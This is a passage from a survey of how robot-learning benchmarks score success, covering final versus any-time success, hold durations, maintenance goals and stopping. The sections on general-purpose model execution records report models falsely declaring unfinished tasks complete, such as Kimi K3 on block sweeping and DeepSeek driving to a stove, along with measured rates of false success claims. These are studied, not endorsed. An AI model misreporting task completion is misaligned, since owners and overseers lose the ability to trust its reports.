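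Strict rules can make an agent fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill. Chen and colleagues audited 645 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra and found that 574 involved a rule or threshold that the benchmark had not fully disclosed. Their examples are limits on joint speed and contact, but the same could happen with a required period of stability. An agent that doesn't know it must hold a state for two seconds may stop after one second and fail.

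### Making the robot declare the end

In Embodied Playground, the agent can end a trial by calling `finish`. The benchmark then evaluates what has already happened and allows no extra time for objects to settle, so the timing of the call matters. Suppose the drawer task required ten successful steps immediately before the call. The arm would pass only if it called `finish` at a step from 49 to 60 or from 209 to 280.

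In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) also let the agent decide when the task is finished. They give coding agents access to a robot's ordinary control software and instruct them to work until the task is physically done, verify the result and then finish. The agents cannot consult the success predicate.

Some systems don't have to judge for themselves when a task is finished. Harness VLA had access to the success predicate while it worked, and it succeeded in 82.4% of trials on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered positions and tasks. A later system, OpenRUA with Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 87.0% without that access. Harness VLA also used trained policies and earlier experience, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helps to know when the task is done.

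Chu and colleagues report success under each benchmark's official predicate. The predicate defines which states count as success, but a scoring program can apply it at every step or only after the agent has finished. The drawer trial passes if the program checks every step, but if it checks only at the end, the result depends on when the agent stops.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *EMMOE*, made the decision to stop into a measure of its own. EMMOE contains 100 household tasks for a simulated mobile robot, and an agent ends its run by choosing the action "End". The *success end rate* is

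SER = successful runs / runs that the agent ended itself.

The seven models tested had success end rates from 25.00% to 60.81%. These are older models, but their results show how the measure works. Each model made 300 runs, so the published percentages imply that OpenAI's o1 ended 223 runs and succeeded in 86 of them, a rate of 38.57%. GPT-4o had fewer than half as many successes but a higher rate, 49.38%, because it ended only 81 runs and succeeded in 40.

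This is partly because o1 tended to give up after several failures, and giving up also counts as ending a run. A low rate can therefore result from a model mistaking an unfinished task for a finished one or deciding that the task is impossible. Espinola and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving models separate `done` and `give_up` functions.

The rate is also poor at detecting the reverse error, in which a run succeeds but never ends. Unless "End" is one of the steps required for success, the formula counts such a run in the numerator but not in the denominator, so a robot that often failed to stop could have a rate above 100%.

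A robot with an ongoing duty should not take an "End" action before its shift is over. Even if it did exactly what its owner wanted, it would have no success end rate during that time.

Here are the results of the main rules on the drawer trial:

| Scoring rule | Verdict | When it is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Any-time success | Success | Step 40 |
| Trial ends at first success | Success | Step 40; the other 260 steps never take place |
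| Ten-step hold | Success | Step 49 |
| Three-second hold | Success | Step 259 |
| Final success | Failure | Step 300 |
| Robot declares the end | Success at 102 of the 300 steps | When the robot stops |
| Open throughout steps 40 to 300 | Failure | Step 61 |

### When any-time scoring makes sense

One good reason to keep the lenient rule is that it makes results comparable with earlier work. Schroeder and colleagues follow earlier work in counting transient successes, and Joshi and colleagues follow the original Meta-World. If either had switched to final success, readers couldn't have told whether a lower score came from a worse policy or a stricter test.

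For many tasks, choosing between any-time and final success makes little difference because the result lasts. A cupboard door, for example, usually stays closed after the robot closes it. For other tasks, final success would be the wrong test. One of the real-robot tasks in *SOLE-R1* is to touch a strawberry, and an arm that touches it and then moves away has completed the task.

The rule also separates reaching a goal from stopping at the right time. Many learned policies can only output movements and have no action for "finished". If such a policy opens the drawer and the trial continues, final scoring penalises it for not stopping, which it was not designed to do.

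Ending a trial once the robot succeeds also saves money, and it doesn't change a score that counts success at any point in the trial. Espinola and colleagues paid about $4,900 for roughly 99,000 calls to AI models, or about five cents per call, and allowed up to 80 calls per trial. Running every successful trial to that limit would have cost more.

Counting a trial as a success if the robot meets the goal at any step becomes misleading when the robot can do so by chance. Suppose a badly trained arm pushes a ball around, and at each step the ball has an independent 1% chance of being within the permitted distance. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in a trial of 100 steps, and 95% in a trial of 300. The chance of success at the last step is 1% in both. Real movements are not independent from step to step, but a longer trial can never lower an any-time score and may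 raise it without any improvement in the robot.

A rule that counts a trial as successful once the goal condition holds doesn't work for maintenance goals. If the instruction is "keep the drawer open" and the drawer is open at the start, the benchmark records a success before the robot has moved. If the benchmark also ends the trial at the first success, it never tests whether the robot keeps the drawer open.

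### Household benchmarks without upkeep

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can use experience from simple household tasks to solve harder ones. Its 268 tasks include putting a cup on a table and tidying a room, which might mean shelving a book, closing a cabinet and switching off a lamp. These examples require the agent to reach a state, not maintain it, although much housework consists of doing the same things again.

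The benchmark represents each task as a graph. Each node is a state of the home, shown in a picture, and each connection is an action that leads to another state. The agent sees the picture, chooses from a list of actions and moves to the next node. The trial ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. For the harder tasks in the main experiment, the shortest route takes 12 steps and the agent can take up to 15.

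The agent moves through the graph only by its own choices, so nobody takes the book down again or turns the lamp back on. In the paper's stated purpose, "continual" refers to the agent's learning, and each task tests a single restoration. To test upkeep, the designers would have to add events the agent does not cause and let the trial continue after the first success.

EMMOE's tasks also end once. Its main score, *task progress*, compares a run with ordered lists of the steps needed to complete the task. In one task, the robot succeeds only if it checks the fridge for bananas before fetching one from elsewhere in the kitchen. The score therefore covers more of the run than a check of the final state would. But the formula only adds matching steps, so a robot that later undoes a step keeps the credit for it.

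The household sequences in Embodied Playground require steps in the right order, a correct final arrangement and one second of stability. This is a thorough test of whether the robot has prepared a tea station, for instance. It isn't a test of whether the tea station will still be in order after people have used it. (RobotWorld has some checks that a result persists, and the results of those belong with the records of general-purpose models.)

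### Measures for a duty

Suppose the instruction in the 300-step trial had been to keep the drawer open while someone put away the cutlery. Three simple measures would describe what happened better than "success" or "failure". Let c_t be 1 if the drawer is open at step t and 0 if it is shut, and let T be the number of steps.

The *share of time satisfied* is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T.

The drawer is open for 21 steps the first time and 81 the second, so it is open for 102 of the 300 steps, or 34%. If the duty begins only when the drawer first opens, the first 39 steps don't count and the share is 102/261, or 39%. A benchmark has to specify which share it uses, especially for short trials.

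The *longest lapse* is the longest unbroken run of steps at which the condition is false. Here it runs from step 61 to step 199, a total of 139 steps, or about seven seconds. The share alone is not enough to determine the longest lapse. A drawer that was repeatedly open for one step and shut for two would have a share of 33% and a longest lapse of only two steps. Neither drawer would be much use to the person with the cutlery, but a machine that tolerates short interruptions might manage with the second.

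The *time to restore* is the number of steps from the start of a lapse until the condition is true again. The first lapse after the drawer opens lasts 139 steps. The second begins at step 281 and is still going on when the trial ends, so its time to restore would be at least 20 steps. An average over completed repairs would omit this lapse and favor a robot that repaired easy lapses quickly but abandoned difficult ones, so a benchmark should report unfinished lapses separately.

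The most important measure depends on the instruction. If "keep the counter clear" means clearing the counter within a time limit each time it gets cluttered, the main measure should be how long the robot takes to clear it, along with the number of lapses that exceeded the limit. If the instruction applies only during set hours, the measures should cover only those hours.

All three also depend on what else happened during the trial. If the arm knocked the drawer shut at step 61, the robot caused its own lapse, but if a person shut it, the same 139 steps measure how well the robot responded. A benchmark therefore needs to log events the robot didn't cause as well as the condition itself, and to include a run with an idle robot for comparison.

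Benchmarks that already run every trial to a fixed length, such as the one in *SOLE-R1*, could calculate the share and the longest lapse without extra simulation. The program already evaluates the predicate during the trial and would only have to save the result at every step. A benchmark that ends the trial at the first success cannot calculate them afterwards, because it never ran the later steps.

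## Experiments on policies that reach a goal and lose it

To measure how often a robot reaches its goal and then loses it, evaluators have to score each trial at least twice, once for whether the robot reached the goal and once for whether it was still there later. The two scores can differ because the robot lost a goal it was trained to keep, or because it passed through the goal state without ever pursuing it.

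### Pushing and lifting a cube

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) measured both on TriFinger, a robot whose three arms surround a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. They recorded thousands of trials on six real robots and in a simulator. In the pushing task, the robot has 15 seconds to bring the cube to within 2 cm of a target on the floor. In the lifting task, it has 30 seconds to raise the cube to a target in the air, and the cube's orientation must also be within 22 degrees of the required one.

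*Momentary success* means that the cube is at the target in a single time step. A trial has *transient success* if this happens at any step, and plain *success* if it happens at the last step, so these are any-time and final success under other names. Gürtler and colleagues also report the share of all time steps at which the cube was at the target. Their best policies, the "experts", produced these results:

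| Task | At the target at some moment | At the target at the end | Share of time at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Pushing, real | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| Lifting, simulated | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| Lifting, real | 87% | 67% | 52% |

The gap is widest for real lifting. In about 480 of the 2,400 trials, the robot got the cube to the target but didn't have it there at the end. That is almost a quarter of the trials in which the cube reached the target, compared with about 6% for real pushing. A lifted cube falls unless the fingers keep gripping it, while a pushed cube stays in place if they don't touch it. To keep its grip, the robot also has to rely on camera estimates of the cube's position that are made only ten times a second and arrive 100 to 200 milliseconds late.

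The first policy's fingers also vibrated, so Gürtler and colleagues trained a second lifting policy with smoothed movements. It dropped the cube less often, especially late in a trial. But in 22% of the trials in which it reached the target, it had lost the target by the end, compared with 23% for the first policy. They counted a drop only if the cube ended up flat on the ground, so many of the losses may have been smaller slips.

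The share of time the cube spends at the target is harder to interpret, because each trial includes the time the robot needs to get it there. A robot that pushes the cube to the target in 3 seconds and never loses it scores 80% over a 15-second trial, so the 78% for real pushing doesn't indicate frequent lapses.

The gap between any-time and final scoring is easier to see in weak policies. One set of recordings contains equal numbers of trials by an expert and by a half-trained policy with random noise in its commands. Gürtler and colleagues give figures for the whole set and for the expert half, from which the half-trained policy's results can be calculated. In simulated pushing, the half-trained policy had the cube at the target at some moment in about 78% of its trials, but at the end in only about 12%. Its success rate was four-fifths of the expert's under any-time scoring and about an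 eighth under final scoring. Gürtler and colleagues point out that a robot is much more likely to push the cube through the target by accident than to stop it there.

Chenevert and colleagues trained their air taxi only to arrive, so it was not rewarded for staying. TriFinger's reward, by contrast, depends on how close the cube is to the target at every step, so a policy earns more by keeping it there. The gap in real lifting is therefore good evidence that holding a cube in the air was difficult for these robots.

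### Changing the instruction midway

A much larger gap in DTU-Bench, the test in which instructions change mid-task, has a different explanation. Jiang and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 40 instruction changes of seven types, including a different object, destination or final state of the scene. The new instruction arrives early, midway or late in the task, for instance while the arm is approaching, lifting or carrying an object. The researchers tested 13 VLA configurations, with 50 starting arrangements for each task.

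A program checks the new goal after each of the 300 actions that follow the change and calculates three scores: *Ever* (any-time success), *Held-10* (a hold of ten observations) and *Final* (final success). Each VLA had 450 trials in which the change concerned the final state of the scene. These are the results for two of them, with their scores on the original tasks for comparison:

| VLA | Original task, Final | New goal, Held-10 | New goal, Final |
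|---|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 90.0% | 64.9% (292 trials) | 0.22% (1 trial) |
| π0.5 | 74.7% | 62.9% (283 trials) | 0.67% (3 trials) |

These policies can sometimes keep a drawer open for more than a moment. Jiang and colleagues restarted 94 pairs of runs from identical situations, with one run in each pair given the new instruction and the other keeping the old one. In 37 of the pairs, both runs passed Held-10 for the new goal.

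All 37 of these pairs involved a change to the final state, so for such changes Held-10 mostly gave credit for a stage of the old task. At the end of the trials, five arms with the new instruction met the new goal and none with the old instruction did. Five out of 94 is a poor result, but the new instruction seems to account for those five successes.

Changes of destination provide a check, because an arm that continues the old task will usually take the object to the wrong place. For these changes, DM0.5's Held-10 scores were 64.4%, 58.8% and 48.8% at the three stages, averaging 57.3%. Its Final score was 57.2%, so the gap between the Held-10 and Final scores almost disappears. When the policy switched to the new task, it rarely undid the result.

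The gap of more than 60 points is therefore mainly a scoring error, in which a ten-observation hold counts a passing stage as success, and is not evidence that the policies are unable to hold a goal. The destination results don't prove that the policies can hold one, since an object on a plate stays there without the robot's help.

Across all 13 configurations, Final scores for changes to the final state ranged from 0% to 5.6%. The highest belonged to OpenVLA, which completed only 34.0% of the original tasks, so some of its successes may have been old tasks that it failed to finish. (This can't be the whole explanation, because WorldVLA was about as bad at the original tasks and scored only 1.1%.)

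When the instruction changed to a different object, the arms often did the old task before the new one. In one task, the instruction changed from putting away a can of soup to putting away cream cheese. DM0.5 had succeeded in 4 of 15 trials after 300 actions and in all 15 after 600, but in every trial it first put the soup in the basket, even though that was no longer part of the instruction.

The arm's position seems to be one reason. In a further test with two objects, DM0.5 and π0.5 each touched the nearer object first in all 40 trials, so they touched the right one first only half the time. After Jiang and colleagues moved the arm to a neutral position, DM0.5 touched the right object first in all 40 trials and π0.5 in 29.

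### Starting without being asked

An arm that stopped moving while the drawer was open would have passed the Final test, but VLAs are bad at staying still, even when they have been given no task.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. Each policy had 200 trials of up to 300 steps. An arm counted as waiting if it touched nothing, completed nothing and stayed within 5 cm of its starting position. No policy waited in any trial. Five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. π0.5 had the highest rate, and most often put a bowl on a plate. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed anything, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 trials.

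In tests by Jang and colleagues, the instruction affected which task two versions of the GR00T policy performed, but not whether the arm moved. When given the instruction for another task in the same scene, the two versions performed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. When given commands such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", neither version ever waited, and they completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of trials.

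Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some datasets leave out the steps in which the robot doesn't move. The policies are therefore never trained on examples of waiting, which a robot on an ongoing duty has to do most of the time.

Suppose a VLA has a standing instruction to put away any cup on the counter, and there is no cup. The experiment's closest test of this used instructions that named an absent object. One GR00T version moved in every such trial and completed some other task in 63.5% of them. A kitchen robot that behaved this way might clear away breakfast and then start rearranging the crockery. Blocking the arm whenever there is no instruction wouldn't prevent this, because a standing instruction stays in force all day.

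Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, which didn't stop any of the policies. Another was a program that compares the first planned movements with those for an empty instruction and blocks the arm if they are nearly the same. It worked for five of the six policies, but it runs this check only once, at the start of a trial.

The third remedy was to retrain a GR00T policy with examples of holding still. In 1,800 trials with empty or meaningless instructions, three retrained versions completed no tasks and almost never touched anything. But tiny movements added up, and only one version usually stayed within 5 cm for 300 steps. None of the remedies kept the arm still when the instruction seemed normal but was impossible to carry out in the scene.

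### Stopping with something in the gripper

A robot that stops partway through a task may be holding something. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms not to perform a particular task, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack. They then let the original policy begin the task and switched to the retrained policy partway through.

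One retrained policy had learned from demonstrations in which the arm breaks off the task and returns to its starting position. When it took over midway, it never placed the bottle on the rack, so the usual measure counted every trial as a successful stop. But 65% of these trials involved a physical incident, such as a dropped bottle. The measure counts both dropping the bottle and continuing to hold it as "not completed", even though a dropped bottle can break.

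The same policy never turned on a forbidden stove when it was in control from the start, but it did so in every trial when it took over midway through the task. It had learned not to begin the task, but this didn't carry over to a task already under way.

Liu and colleagues had more success with training examples that show the arm what to do instead. At every stage of the forbidden task, the arm stays where it is and the gripper keeps its current command. These policies completed the forbidden task in only 1.3% of trials on average, with no recorded incidents. The examples had to cover the whole task. Policies that learned to hold still only from the stages before the gripper closes didn't begin the task, but they completed it in 98.7% to 100% of trials when they took over after it had begun.

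The robot that stops in effect has a new maintenance goal, to keep hold of the bottle. Liu and colleagues tested how well a robot keeps to such a goal over time by doubling the trial length from 220 to 440 actions on four tasks that involve putting a bowl on a plate. On three tasks, the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of every trial. On the fourth, it was touching the bowl in 32.5% of trials, down from 72.5%, and the arm completed the forbidden task in 37.5% of trials. A scripted command to stay put kept contact with the bowl in every trial on all four tasks. This comparison favours the script, because Liu and colleagues had chosen tasks on which it worked.

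Letting go of an object can be useful if the robot needs its gripper for something else. In DTU-Bench, Jiang and colleagues tried a short program that opens the gripper and moves the arm back before the policy starts on a different object. It raised π0.5's successes from 1 to 19 out of 50 and DM0.5's from 4 to 24. It also dropped the first object in 49 of the 50 trials for each policy.

Stopping is therefore an action that can itself affect the condition the robot is supposed to maintain. Suppose a kitchen robot is told to stop while lifting a glass off the counter. If it puts the glass back, the glass is safe but the counter is no longer clear. If it keeps holding the glass, the counter stays clear for as long as the robot's grip lasts. As Liu and colleagues note, holding isn't always the right choice, because an unstable object may need to be put down with a controlled movement.

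### Choosing when to stop

Similarly, a planning program has to determine when a plan is complete before the robot moves. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compares two methods for this, in an experiment first published in *Text2Motion* (2023). In the first, a language model translates the instruction into a goal that a program can check, such as "the red box and the blue box are on the rack", and planning ends when the predicted state meets this goal. In the second, the model scores "stop" as one of the options at every step.

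In 120 simulated runs, the method with predicted goals had a success rate 10% higher than the method that scores a "stop" option. It also needs only one query to the language model, and a person can inspect the goal before the robot acts. Scoring a "stop" option can in theory handle any goal that people can express in language, but the six test tasks did not test this because their goals needed only "and" and "or".

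All the goals in this comparison describe a final state, so neither method had to handle a maintenance goal. If the model translated "keep the counter clear" into "nothing is on the counter", the plan would end once the robot removed the last plate.

More recent methods for VLAs mostly look for the same kind of ending:

- *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) defines the completion time of each instruction as the first success event.
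- *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (2026) describes a program that compares the current camera image with stored images of past successes and stops the robot if the match is close enough. One image may not distinguish a drawer that the arm has left open from one that it is about to close.
- *SurgeCount* (2026), on a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges, adds a learned stop signal. The signal has to last for ten control steps, and then the arms freeze where they are.
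- *SeqVLA* (2025) uses a similar signal but sends the arm back to its home position. With a strict threshold the robot rarely stopped, and with a loose one it often stopped too early.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a VLA should hand control back to the general-purpose model that gives it instructions. Detecting success worked well even when the detector made a moderate number of errors, while predicting the required time in advance did worst. A robot on duty could use such a detector to determine when it has finished removing a cup, but another program would have to keep the duty going.

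### What a tabletop leaves out

In the simulated tabletop trials, nobody puts an object back on the table or closes a drawer that the robot has opened. Once an object is at rest in the right place, the robot can keep it there by doing nothing. The experiments therefore measure whether a robot undoes its own result, not whether it notices and corrects someone else's changes.

The TriFinger work comes a little closer to testing recovery, because the simulator pushed the cube with random forces while the expert policies were learning. Gürtler and colleagues added these pushes to make the policies more robust, but their success measures don't show how quickly a robot recovers from a push.

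The trials are also short. Some of Jang and colleagues' retrained arms drifted more than 5 cm within 300 actions, and many of Liu and colleagues' arms lost contact with a bowl within 440. These figures are not enough to predict how far an arm would drift in an afternoon, because the errors might level off or get worse. The range of situations is narrow too. Jang and colleagues used a single kitchen layout, and DTU-Bench's results on changed final states come from three tasks.

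Some of these limits remain in experiments on real hardware. The TriFinger policies had trouble getting the cube back from the edge of the arena, so after each trial a prerecorded movement pushed it towards the middle. A household robot with a cup stuck behind the kettle would have to get it out by itself or ask for help.

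## Execution records of general-purpose models controlling robots

The learned policies in the tabletop trials only output movements, so evaluators had to guess from an arm's path whether it had "finished". General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also output text describing what they are doing and why. When one of them controls a simulated robot, researchers can compare its statement that a task is complete with the simulator's record.

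Yang and colleagues published execution records for RobotWorld in October 2026. Its 84 tasks come from 20 earlier projects and range from plugging in a charger to juggling a ball with a drone. Five models each attempted every task once. In each turn, a model receives camera images or measurements, may do calculations, and then requests a movement lasting a set number of control steps. The simulation pauses while the model generates its response.

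If a model reports that it has finished, the episode still continues until the task ends or the model uses up its budget of control steps or of calls that don't move the robot. The records therefore show what a model does after it has wrongly decided that it is done.

### From a continuing reward to a completion test

Some of the original environments have no finish. They give the robot a reward at every step, for example for walking at a commanded speed, and a high total doesn't establish that the robot did what someone asked. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote explicit completion tests for some of the walking and flying tasks. Several of their tests require a state to last:

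| Task | What has to last | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a courtyard route and park | Right place and heading, almost no speed | 0.8 s |
| Four-legged robot recovers from pushes | Near its goal, slow and upright | The final 2 s of 20 s |
| Drone steadies a hanging load | Load near its target and slow, little swing, drone nearly level | The final 2 s of about 8 s |
| Drone juggles a ball | Ball in the air with nothing supporting it, after at least four high hits | The final 0.6 s of 16 s |

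Near the end of an episode, a robot can't recover from a broken hold, just as it can't recover from a breach of a fixed window. If the hanging load swings out of bounds after five seconds, the drone has time for another two-second hold, but if this happens after seven seconds, the episode will end before the drone can complete one.

The conversion gives every task a clear verdict, so researchers can count successes across robots whose rewards have nothing in common. It also stops a robot from passing merely because it didn't fall over. But the verdict ignores most of the episode. A four-legged robot could stand outside the permitted area for 17 seconds, walk into it and pass, while another could stand in the right place for 19 seconds, step out and fail. The original reward was closer to a maintenance goal. The new test is an achievement goal with a rest period and a deadline. (Yang and colleagues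 keep the original rewards as diagnostic information, but don't count them towards the score.)

### Two drone flights

Opus 5.5 passed the task with the hanging load, in which it controlled the drone's four rotors directly while random pushes disturbed the load. The drone is hard to control because extra thrust may correct the height but make the load swing, and because the motors respond with a delay. Opus calculated a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that turns measured errors into corrections, and kept checking its commands against new measurements.

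The load had to stay within 15 cm of its target, move no faster than 20 cm per second and swing no more than 10 degrees, while the drone could tilt no more than 15 degrees. The test required Opus to meet all four conditions at once for 2 seconds, and it met them for the last 2.15 seconds of the flight. The margin was about nine control steps, at 62 steps per second. The load ended 3.9 cm from its target and was moving at 1.5 cm per second, so the small margin doesn't mean that Opus was about to lose control. A longer flight might have shown a much longer hold.

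Astra's drone had to balance an upright pendulum and keep its tip near a target. The tip ended 2.45 cm from the target, closer than Opus's load was to its own, but Astra failed two requirements. The tip had to stay within 20 cm of the target from 0.5 seconds onwards, but it was outside that limit at that point. Astra also had to meet stricter conditions, including a 10 cm limit, for the whole of the final second, but met them for only the last 0.565 seconds.

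With another half-second of flight, Astra might have completed the hold. No amount of extra time could have undone the early breach, so the task was lost almost as soon as it started. Here is how the two flights would score under different rules:

| Rule | Opus 5.5, hanging load | Astra, pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Final conditions true at some step | Pass | Pass |
| Final conditions true at the last step | Pass | Pass |
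| Final conditions true for the required time | Pass | Fail |
| Within 20 cm from 0.5 s onwards | Not required | Fail |

These flights test whether a model can maintain a state, but not whether it can work out that it needs to, because the instructions for both drones were to continue until the episode ended. A kitchen robot told to "keep the counter clear" has to infer from the word "keep" that the task is ongoing.

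### Balance and tracking

Overall, Astra completed 16 of the 84 tasks (19.0%) and Opus completed 13 (15.5%). Kimi K3 completed two, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed one each. Yang and colleagues also grouped the tasks by what they demand, and some tasks belong to more than one group:

| Demand | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position, orientation or place | 13 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
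| Difficult contact, such as insertion or pouring | 6 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| Balance and tracking | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Timing an action to a moving object | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

So the model that was better at reaching states was worse at keeping them. Juggling shows the difference within one task. Both models wrote controllers based on the drone's physics and typically moved it for three control steps at a time. After about 143 steps, each had hit the ball three times. Astra let the ball drop too low at step 188, while Opus juggled for all 800 steps and made 15 hits.

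With only one episode per task, the difference in balance and tracking could easily be luck. If the two models are equally good and their results differ on just three of the 20 tasks, the same model would do better on all three a quarter of the time.

Astra's overall lead also depends on the limits that Yang and colleagues chose. They limited how many calls a model could make without moving the robot, and they set the total limits for each task from Astra's records. Opus does more calculation between movements. It succeeded in three tasks after passing the limit, but these count as failures. If they counted as successes, the two models would tie at 16.

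### Claims of success on unfinished tasks

In a block-sweeping task, Kimi K3 returned its empty left arm to the starting position and wrongly declared the task complete at step 861 of 1,000. It then made 69 more calls that only changed the height of the empty arm, until the steps ran out. Opus completed the same task, so it was achievable.

DeepSeek had to drive a robot to a stove. It reported that it had arrived because the stove was visible nearby and the robot seemed to be touching the counter. After a prompt to continue, it adjusted the robot's position, but at step 345 it judged that no more movement was necessary and sent zero-speed commands for the remaining 105 steps. The checker never recorded a success.

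Neither case is good evidence that a model can't stop, because the episode went on whether or not the model thought it was finished. Kimi and DeepSeek had to do something with the remaining steps, but they didn't use them to test their conclusion. DeepSeek's commands would have been correct if the robot had been in the right place, since a robot stays at a stove by keeping its speed at zero.

A model can also stop too early when its own announcement ends the episode. Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases (*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, 2026). In eight of the cases, the model has to steer a simulated body to a seat and sit down. In one where the seat was a couch, Gemini 4 Argon and an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both issued the command "sit", declared that they were seated and stopped. Both failed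 the check, after using 44 and 70 of the 101 available rounds respectively.

Huang and colleagues call this a stopping misjudgement. The models seem to have treated issuing a command as proof that it had worked. But the check doesn't show which condition was missing, and none of the ten models passed any of the eight sitting tasks, so we can't tell how far the two bodies were from sitting properly or whether more rounds would have helped.

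### Reaching, holding and judging

A failed episode may involve a robot that never reached the required state, one that reached it but didn't keep it, or a model that misjudged how things stood. These can occur separately:

| Episode | Reached the state? | Kept it long enough? | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, pouring from a bottle | No | Did not arise | Correctly noticed its failed grasps |
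| Kimi K3, sweeping blocks | No | Did not arise | Wrongly declared success |
| DeepSeek, driving to the stove | No | Did not arise | Wrongly declared success |
| Astra, balancing a pendulum | Yes | No | None reported |

In the pouring task, Kimi knocked the bottle over and couldn't pick it up again. It needed better control of the arm, or perhaps an earlier change of approach, because it had detected that something was wrong. In the sweeping task, Kimi needed to look at the blocks again, since better control would not have helped once it had stopped. Astra's pendulum had to settle sooner, and a more accurate final position would have made no difference.

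Deciding whether to give up is a separate judgement from deciding whether the task is finished. Opus dropped a mug while trying to hang it up, and later decided that its last 35 steps were too few to grasp and hang one, so it used them to move the arm back to its starting position. It correctly judged that the task was unfinished, but the record doesn't show whether 35 steps were in fact too few.

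A model can also lose a state it has reached, notice the loss and restore the state. Huang and colleagues describe a sequence in which DeepSeek had to fetch a block before stacking it. After an attempt to carry the block, the block's measured height was back at about 2 cm, and DeepSeek kept trying to retrieve it until round 27. It finished the sequence in 37 rounds, compared with 18 for Opus. The two runs would receive the same score if only the final result counted.

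The false claims in these records all concern whether a robot had reached a state. A model could also misjudge whether a robot had held a state, for example by counting a load as steady for two seconds when it had just swung out of bounds. RobotWorld's drone tasks are unlikely to reveal this error, because the model has to keep flying to the end either way.

### How often a claim of success is wrong

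Yang and colleagues chose their cases to explain how failures happen, so the cases don't show how common false claims are. Two other benchmarks provide counts.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, gave six models control of a simulated two-armed robot in November 2026. The models had to learn a rule from a text or a video, such as the order in which to load blocks into a box, and then apply it. They could end a run by pressing either "Done" or "Give up". The failed runs ended as follows:

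| Model | Pressed "Done" | Gave up | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 50% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26% | 73% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 76% | 0% |

Opus succeeded in 27 of 100 runs on these tasks, and Astra in 26. If the percentages above apply to those runs, and if every successful run ended with "Done", Opus pressed "Done" 68 times and was right 40% of the time, while Astra pressed it 44 times and was right 59% of the time. An owner would have to check either model's work, but Astra would more often report that it had failed.

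*CodeActionBench* (2026) found more reliable claims in an easier setting, in the sense that the agents succeeded more often. Its three agent configurations had to judge the result from camera images, the robot's state and contact feedback. Each made 75 attempts:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Success claimed on a failed attempt | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
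| Failure claimed on a successful attempt | 1 of 55 | 0 of 37 | 1 of 34 |

The agents hardly ever mistook a success for a failure, but two of them claimed success in roughly a third or a quarter of their failed attempts. Many other failed attempts ended without any claim. A robot's report that the counter is clear therefore deserves much more doubt than a report that it couldn't move a cup.

### Paused time and short holds

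The pauses in RobotWorld matter most for tasks that involve keeping something steady. Opus made 274 requests to the robot during its 16 seconds of juggling, or one every 0.06 seconds of simulated time. The simulation was paused before each request, so Opus had no time limit for thinking. At the same rate, an hour of juggling would take about 62,000 requests.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, measured what happens when the clock keeps running. Their benchmark includes 54 tasks that models attempted both with pauses and without them. These are the results for the three strongest models:

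| Model | Solved with pauses | Solved without pauses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

The models also used different methods with and without pauses. In 61% of a sample of attempts with pauses, the model mostly sent one batch of commands at a time and looked at the result before choosing the next. Without pauses, it used a program in 97% of attempts, and in most of these the program itself ran the control loop. RobotWorld didn't allow such programs during its evaluation, so its results may underestimate what a model could do by writing a good controller and letting it run. They also overestimate what a model could do by steering a real drone one call at a time.

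Pausing the simulation while the model thinks also affects household duties, though less obviously. Nobody can put down a cup during the pause, so a robot that takes a minute to decide where a plate belongs would find the rest of the counter unchanged. Its lapses would look shorter than they would in a real kitchen.

Wang and colleagues' comparison and RobotWorld are both limited by having only one attempt per task, and all their results come from simulation. In the tasks that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, the longest required hold is two seconds. That is too short to test whether a model would still be checking the counter after three uneventful hours, or whether it would retain the goal it was given.

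## Robots on continuing duty

Some robots have work with no final state. In *persistent surveillance*, a robot keeps gathering information about several areas, such as stretches of forest where a fire could start. What it learns on each visit gradually goes out of date, so the surveillance continues after each visit ends.

### The longest gap between visits

The usual temporal logic formula for patrolling accepts routes with gaps of any length between visits. In *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Smith, Tůmová and colleagues (2010) chose among these routes by minimising the longest gap. In their example, a robot on a road network repeatedly gathers data at three places and has to upload it at one of two others after each gathering. The aim is to minimise the longest time between uploads.

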